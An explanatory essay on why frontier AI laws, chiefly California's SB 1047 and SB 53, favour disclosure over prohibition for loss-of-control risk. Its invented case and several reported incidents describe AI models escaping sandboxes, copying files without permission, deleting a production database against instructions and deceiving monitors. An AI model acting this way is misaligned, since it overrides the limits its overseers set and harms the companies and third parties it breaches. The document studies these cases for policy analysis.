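# Why laws on AI loss of control rely on disclosure rather than prohibition

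## What loss of control means in law, and what kinds of duty a law can impose

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the possibility in the early decades of computing. In the 2020s, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union wrote rules for companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at the leading edge of capability. Loss of control is among the dangers those rules address. Most of the rules require developers to publish their safety plans, assess their risks and report incidents. For the most part, they do not forbid anyone to build or release a dangerous model.

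### A narrow meaning and a wide one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for AI developers uses a wider definition, which requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

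Many cases fall between the two definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The wide definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the narrow one does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control: "deviation" for events that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" for permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The terms are useful, but the scheme is cruder than it looks because it uses that one estimate to measure both how bad an event is and how hard it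 is to stop.

The better definition depends on its purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow one because it concerns emergency response, and catastrophes call for a different urgency than ordinary failures. That definition would be nearly useless in a law meant to give early warning, because the first report would arrive when little could still be done. Under the wide definition, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, and no agency wants a report of every such case.

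Loss of control also depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that it is always relative to somebody and to some level. A company can lose control of one experiment while keeping control of its computers, and the public may have had no control over either.

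### Capability, behavior and conduct

The discussion from here on uses an invented case in which a developer has trained a model but not released it. Engineers are testing the model in a sandbox, a closed set of computers with no permitted route to any other network. On a Monday in May, an engineer reads the weekend's logs and finds that the model, which had been given a batch of programming bugs to fix, exploited a flaw in the sandbox software, reached the company's internal network and copied files from a server it had no permission to use. The engineer ends the run. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the launch is due in June. The case resembles recent incidents described by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' test environments.

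A statute could target three things in this story. The first is the model's capability, here its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The second is its behavior, because it used that skill when nobody had told it to. The third is the developer's conduct, including the quality of the sandbox and the decision to leave the logs unread until Monday. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists three requirements for a serious loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so.

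A law that targets capability needs a way to measure it, and the usual proxy is the amount of computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) show in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* how quickly that proxy became outdated. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it did more computation while answering. A threshold based on training compute would almost certainly have missed it.

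Behavior is even harder to write into a statute. Researchers dispute which tendencies are dangerous and how to detect them, and such tendencies are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to establish. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law covers a company only once it discovers a dangerous property, the company has an incentive not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies above a certain size, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and regulate their conduct. A court can order a company to change its conduct, but conduct is less closely tied to the danger, since a company can follow every prescribed procedure and still have a model break out of its sandbox.

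### From a ban on lying to a ban on building

The mildest duty is a ban on false statements. A developer whose model has escaped its test environment may stay silent about the escape. It violates the ban only if it makes a false claim, such as assuring customers on a sales page that no model has ever left its test environment.

A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish information or report it to an authority, usually at fixed times. For example, a law might require a safety plan once a year and test results when a model goes on sale. Under such a law, the plan would have been public before that weekend in May, with a passage on how the company contains models under test. The company would disclose the escape in June, with the test results required at release. If it instead kept the model for its own engineers, it might never disclose the escape. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal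 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace gaps like this to an assumption that frontier AI rules inherited from product law, where obligations begin when a product reaches the market. The gap is unfortunate because models in internal use often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with wider access to a company's code.

An incident reporting law requires the developer to tell an authority about a defined kind of event within a set number of hours or days, typically counting from discovery, which here means Monday. Whether the company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. Under that wording, the company might well conclude that it has nothing to report. A law meant to catch warning signs has to cover events that caused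 no harm, and even then it works only if someone reads the logs.

Under the duties described so far, the developer may run a weak sandbox as long as it reports the results honestly and promptly. A risk-management duty also requires the developer to assess a risk and reduce it, by means that it largely chooses. Before the first test, the developer must estimate how likely an escape is and decide how strong the sandbox has to be. After the weekend, it would have to redo the estimate and repair the sandbox before testing resumed. The American advocacy group ARI complains, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no existing law or proposal requires safety practices that adequately address the risk. That claim is too broad if it includes the EU, but requiring disclosure does differ from requiring adequate practices, because a company can publish its practices in full even if they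 are poor.

In an independent audit, someone outside the company does the checking. Its effect depends heavily on what the auditor checks and when. An auditor who reviews procedures would ask whether the company followed its written plan for sandbox tests, and could pass a company whose plan was bad. An auditor who tests the model would try to make it escape again. A yearly audit might not reach the May incident until December, long after the launch. An audit before release could affect the launch, but the auditor could block it only if the law required a favorable result first.

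A deployment ban forbids the release or use of a model whose risk exceeds a stated standard, such as "unreasonable risk". Release remains lawful by default, and the company is the first to judge whether a model exceeds the standard. For example, if a model broke out of a sandbox and engineers then retrained it, the company would have to decide before release whether it still poses an unreasonable risk, and a court might later disagree. If the ban covers only release to customers, the company's own staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

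Under licensing, the developer may not proceed until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a version based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Before training, the developer applies for an authorization and describes the model, its expected capabilities and the security measures. While training runs under monitoring, the regulator lists requirements for deployment and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. Deployment becomes lawful once the model has passed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval for training, for releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and for giving outsiders access to the model through a programming interface. In the example, the regulator could have examined the sandbox months earlier, and the escape would weigh on its decision about June.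 But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model's readiness, and that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

The strictest kind of duty is a ban on development, which forbids training certain models at all, such as those above some level of capability or computing power. The engineer's discovery would then matter mainly as evidence, because the company would have committed the offense when it began the training run.

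This order of severity is approximate. A risk-management duty with a demanding standard and heavy fines may constrain a company more than a deployment ban that no prosecutor knows how to prove was violated.

### Before harm or after it

Lawyers also sort duties by when the law intervenes. Licensing applies before anyone is hurt, while liability applies afterward, when the injured party sues. The prospect of paying damages still gives the company a reason to be careful in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell lists four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the whole harm, whether that party might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

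For loss of control, these considerations support different approaches. The developer knows far more about its model than any agency does, which favors liability, because liability lets the developer choose the precautions. But a catastrophe could exceed the assets of any company, and a company that cannot pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. There may also never be a lawsuit. Nobody can sue over what happened that weekend in May, because nobody outside the company lost anything. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes another case in which acting after the harm is not enough. AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day and the police pursue each one, but the developer of the model may face no consequences.

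Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he argued that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator's knowledge is limited and the threat of a lawsuit is weakened.

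A disclosure duty applies before harm occurs but does not prevent harm by itself. It can narrow the gap in knowledge that makes direct regulation clumsy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach on roughly this ground. It argues that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step. The argument is good as long as somebody has the power to act on the evidence in time.

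### Rules and standards

A duty can be a fixed rule or a standard. "Report any unauthorized connection from a test environment within three days" is a rule. "Take reasonable care to keep models contained" is a standard, and a court decides what it required after looking at what the company did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice in terms of cost. Rules typically cost more to write, because somebody must work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to follow and apply, because the company and then the judge must work out what the standard requires each time. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn at little cost what it requires.

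However, a specific rule can miss dangerous cases and include harmless ones. The three-day rule covers the weekend in May, but it would not cover a model that talked an engineer into copying the files, and it might well cover a harmless misconfiguration. A "reasonable care" standard applies to all of these cases, but the developer has to guess in May what a judge will think some years later, with few precedents and industry practices that change every few months. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, which leaves developers with neither a rule nor a standard to comply with.

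Disclosure probably appeals to legislatures partly because they can write it as a precise rule, such as "publish this document by this date", without knowing what makes a model dangerous. To write an equally precise ban on dangerous models, a legislature would need that knowledge. Without it, the legislature has to use a phrase like "unreasonable risk" and leave the courts to decide what it means.

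Actual statutes combine these duties. A duty to publish is worth little unless the law also forbids publishing falsehoods, and California's SB 53 requires both published frameworks and incident reports. The EU AI Act and its code of practice add a duty to keep risk acceptable. "Disclosure rather than prohibition" therefore describes the laws' emphasis, and it fits the American states best. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as having chosen transparency over restrictions on capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory bills failed to gain traction, while modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

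## California's SB 1047: a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, vetoed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which combined most of the duties described above. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire auditors and report incidents. It would also have banned them from deploying unreasonably risky models. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

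### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, if that training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

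The bill defined the developer's duties in terms of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included the same level of harm from a model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if its conduct would be a serious enough crime had a human committed it. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity.

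The bill's words about limited oversight come closest to loss of control, but they describe something different. A customer may choose to leave an AI agent unsupervised while still being able to stop it at any time, and the bill would have covered the damage it did. A model that nobody could stop would have fallen outside the definition until it threatened harm on an enormous scale. A court would also have had to decide which crime a human would have committed by doing what the model did, and whether that human would have acted with intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

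Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol" that set out its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and to publish a redacted copy. More generally, the developer had a risk-management duty, written as a standard, to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging that care, a court could consider the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies.

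From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Because the requirements included reasonable care, the auditor would have had to check more than paperwork. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report, but would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The bill would also have given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. In the invented case from May, the engineer reads the logs on Monday, so the report would have been due on Thursday. It is less clear whether the company would have had to file one. The bill's list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, and the escape from the sandbox fits both descriptions. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase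 the risk of a critical harm, and a company lawyer could have argued that copying a few files did not.

### What the ban covered

The bill would have barred developers from using a model or making it available to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It exempted use solely for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could have built and studied a dangerous model without breaking the ban.

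The exemption did not cover ordinary internal use. The test in May was lawful under the ban because it was an evaluation. If the company had then used the same model to work on its own software, the ban would have applied, as it did to the launch in June. SB 1047 thus avoided the gap for internal use that Kwon and Casper describe.

The bill did not require any official to approve a release, however. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. If the attorney general disagreed with a company's assessment, the dispute would have gone to court. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent. For a model just above the $100 million threshold,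 those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to stop.

### How the bill moved away from enforcement before harm

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more power to act before harm occurred. The version that the California State Assembly's privacy committee analyzed in the summer of 2024 would have created a new Division of Frontier Models to oversee developers, let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been hurt, and required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

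The AI company Anthropic (2024) objected to this in a letter of July 23. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods. As evidence, it said its executives had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that companies publish a protocol whose content the state would not dictate. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a company's poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted the new division abolished and the deadline for incident reports extended from 72 hours to 15 days.

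Wiener accepted much of this on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments abolished the division, removed the threat of perjury and limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They kept the 72-hour deadline but replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

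Press accounts disagreed about how much power the amended bill left the attorney general. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that this power had been narrowed but not removed, and the final text supports that reading. But Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The ban in the version that reached Newsom would therefore have been hard to enforce against a company whose risky model had been released but had not yet caused harm.

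In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. Anthropic did not want a law that required only transparency, because companies could then announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability.

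### The arguments against the bill

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. They complained in their letter that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Lofgren had already told Wiener that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

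Bengio and colleagues replied that the timing was uncertain but the risks were probable enough to justify testing. They added that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have a reason to mind, because they would have to pay for audits and protocols whether or not a catastrophe ever came. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a better answer in *Setting the Record Straight*, where Gandhi agreed that deepfakes needed legislation too but saw no reason why one bill had to deal with everything.

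The opponents had a stronger case about the tests than about the risks. Meta wrote to Wiener in June that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). An industry coalition letter from SIIA (2024), a software trade association, urged California to wait until the federal standards agency NIST had finished its work. Gandhi answered that NIST had issued guidance in July, that the leading companies had already promised the White House to run such tests, and that the bill required only reasonable care. This is a fair defense of the duty to test. It helps the ban less, because a developer can publish an inconclusive test result but cannot tell from it whether a release is legal.

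Investors and trade groups also argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than those who build it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that existing law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, so a bill aimed at the technology added little. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024) called this focus on the technology the bill's fundamental problem and said no amendment could fix it. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill was like forbidding people to produce raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them.

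Anthropic, which also builds models, disagreed. It accepted that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but argued that developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so they should investigate how people might misuse it and take reasonable precautions. The amended bill also held a developer responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The argument about misuse hardly applies to loss of control. When a model breaks out of a sandbox without being told to, there is no criminal user to prosecute, and only the developer could have prevented the escape.

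The dispute over open models was harder to settle. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations" on companies that do this. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop publishing weights, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Mozilla (2024) sent the legislature a letter of concern with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organizations that work on open models.

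Supporters could point out that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Gandhi added that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for it. But the bill also required the developer to test what might happen if others modified the model, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, so it has to be far more confident before release than one that can cut off a customer. The bill would probably have discouraged some open releases, which people who fear the irreversible spread of dangerous models may consider an advantage.

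In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and America's competitive position, and it warned of a patchwork of state laws. The letter said little about the bill's details, and Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also asked California to defer to the federal government, although they praised the bill's new public reporting requirements. Gandhi observed that Congress could override California by passing its own law, and the bill expressly gave way to federal law. Anthropic did not expect Congress to act in time, and two years later the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

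### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted only part of the opponents' case. He explicitly disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and with those who said California had no role in solving it. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", but the message never mentions the deployment ban.

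His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". o1-mini suggests that his concern about the threshold was reasonable, but a ban could meet this objection by covering more models or choosing them differently.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. This criticism is true of the protocols and audits, which the bill would have required of every covered developer, but it applies less to the ban, because developers could still have released any model that posed no unreasonable risk. The setting is also a poor predictor of loss of control. In the invented case,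 the model was fixing programming bugs, which is about as basic a task as a company could give it.

Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology is hard to hold against SB 1047. The bill provided for annual updates to its computing thresholds, relied on a flexible standard of care, and required developers to consider outside guidance as it developed.

Newsom's objection about evidence does apply to a ban as such. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. To apply a ban on unreasonable risk, somebody has to determine how much risk a model poses, and in 2024 nobody had an accepted method. A disclosure duty can work without one. But Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough, so a governor could make the same argument every year. He also worried about innovation in a state that he said was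 home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That worry counts against a ban, since blocking a release costs a company more than publishing a document does, but it would also count against any other costly safety rule.

Newsom's written reasons for the veto may not fully explain it. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The center's sister organization had sponsored the bill, so this account comes from the losing side, but eight House Democrats are on record as opposing the bill. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and in 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the group's recommendations.

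### The veto in hindsight

Debate over the bill resumed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Wiener told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's first AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake.

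A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Since SB 53 followed only one year after the veto, the estimate best fits the provisions that SB 53 left out, especially the mandatory audits. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the amendments in 2024 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also regretted the loss of the audits and of an obligation to take further precautions. None of the bill's defenders quoted by Mission Local mentioned the deployment ban, which is understandable because the agents escaped during an internal test and the ban exempted reasonable evaluation.

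Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, did not concede an error but replied that he had signed SB 53 and that it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, through an AI safety institute with authority over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blamed for the incident. Most of the other signatories declined to comment or did not respond.

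OpenAI, whose leadership had opposed SB 1047, shifted further and now wanted SB 53 strengthened. It also supported two bills on AI auditing that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. One law sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and the other requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029.

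## California's SB 53: published frameworks and incident reports

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, he asked three experts to advise California on governing advanced AI: Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published its final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

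### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles that it summed up as "trust but verify", without supporting or opposing any particular bill. Under these principles, the state trusts AI companies to choose their own safety practices, because the companies know most about their models. It then requires them to publish those practices and helps other people check them through outside evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

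The argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers lack the evidence to decide what else to require. Bommasani and colleagues noted that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, so lawmakers had no equivalent of the randomized trials that guide medicine. They recommended policies that generate evidence, so that later rules would be better informed. For example, if every large developer has to publish how it tests for dangerous capabilities, legislators can see which tests are common, which companies skip them, and whether the law should make some of them mandatory. Little was public in 2024, when a transparency index that the group relied on gave the major developers an average score of 31 percent for what they disclosed about reducing risks.

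The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, called the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, restated the dilemma in November 2026. Some of the evidence had arrived by then, as models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. The guide predicted that such incidents would become more frequent and said California still had to ensure that the government learns enough about serious ones. Several contributors have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the law: Cuéllar at Anthropic, an adviser to the project at OpenAI, and one of the writers at the state office that receives the incident reports.

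The evidence may also come too late. With most products, early accidents harm few people and teach regulators what to fix. Under the narrow definition of loss of control, the first conclusive accident might be irreversible. The working group thought lawmakers could act before harm occurred. It accepted theory and simulation as evidence, and pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it could do. One of its case studies supports stricter rules early on. Academics warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's worm infected 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and the weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network.

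SB 53's timetable illustrates this objection, because disclosure on that schedule helps mainly with dangers that give a year or two of warning. A developer might report an incident in the spring of 2026, but the first annual summary of such reports is not due to reach the Legislature until 2027. State officials may forward a report to the Legislature or the governor sooner, but they do not have to. Any new law prompted by the summary would then take time to pass. SB 53 itself took almost nine months from introduction to signature.

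### Who has to publish what

The enacted law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer has some basic duties, but most of the law's requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

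SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, which Newsom had criticized for singling out the largest models. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that small companies can build risky models too, and that the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated September 11. Newsom still signed the bill, which suggests that the threshold alone was not a decisive objection to SB 1047 in 2024, though he may have minded a crude threshold less when the burden on companies was light.

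A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight
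- a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The words about evading control go further than SB 1047, which mentioned unsupervised models but not models that escape their developer. But evasion alone is not enough. In the invented case from May, where the model evaded its developer's control for a weekend, the company would still have to ask whether such an escape could foreseeably lead to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

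Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it reviews those measures before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. Other topics include protecting unreleased weights, responding to critical safety incidents, and addressing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company in the example would therefore probably have had to explain, before that weekend, how it guards against a model escaping a sandbox.

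SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic in the framework, but it lets the company choose that approach and sets no minimum standard for it. A developer could satisfy the duty to publish by honestly describing a weak sandbox. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no provision of the law requires due care.

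When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only provide basic information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, which many companies already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they explain the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years.

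SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a company does not release. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They partly close the gap that Kwon and Casper describe, because an official can now learn of a dangerous model before any customer uses it. However, SB 53 does not give that official the power to make the company act.

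The state can also learn what happens inside a company from its employees. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Suppose the engineer who read the logs has such a job and is fired after reporting a violation to the attorney general. If she sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The protection does not cover contractors, who include many of the outside specialists that companies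 hire to test their models.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

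SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and can face a penalty for not complying with it. The July version of the bill, set out in the same committee's *SB 53* analysis of July 16 (2025), required developers only to "write, implement" and publish a framework. Legislators made the duty to comply explicit while weakening much of the rest of the bill.

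What the company must do depends on what it has promised. Suppose the framework in the example says that an engineer will read the logs of every sandbox test within 12 hours. The company then broke the law when it left the weekend's logs until Monday, even though SB 53 itself contains no rule about logs. Likewise, if a framework says that the company will not release a model above a certain threshold of danger, releasing one is a violation, so SB 53 can work as a deployment ban whose terms the developer writes.

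The developer can also change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law seems to allow a company to drop an inconvenient promise, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. A company that never made the promise faces even less risk. Since specific commitments are the easiest to break, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write vague ones.

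The July version partly addressed vagueness. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer had followed its framework. The auditor would also have recorded any passage too unclear to check. The September version dropped both the audits and the requirement to describe the framework "in specific detail". The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued that a published technique should not bind a developer once a better one exists, and that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices was almost like a bank posting the locations of its cameras online.

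Without the audits, SB 53 follows the "trust" part of the working group's "trust but verify" approach much more than the "verify" part. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended legal protection for independent researchers who test models, which the law does not provide. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, but it can report that it involved none.

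### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The enacted law lists four kinds of incident, while the version that left the committee in July listed five and defined most of them more broadly.

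| Incident | July 2025 version | Enacted version | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or tampering with them | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Included | Same words, but a narrower definition of catastrophic risk | Not necessarily, because property damage also counts as harm |
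| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Same, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| Crossing a danger threshold | A model reaches a threshold set by the developer for the first time | Removed | No |

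Only the deception category now covers events that have not yet done any harm. In the May case the model escaped and copied files but injured nobody and damaged nothing, so the company would have to report it only if the model had deceived the company. The exception for deliberate tests would not apply, because the engineers were testing whether the model could fix bugs and were not trying to provoke an escape. The company's lawyer could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is not a "deceptive technique", and that a few copied files do not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company makes the first judgment itself and would probably conclude that it had nothing to report. Whether such an escape must be reported became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment.

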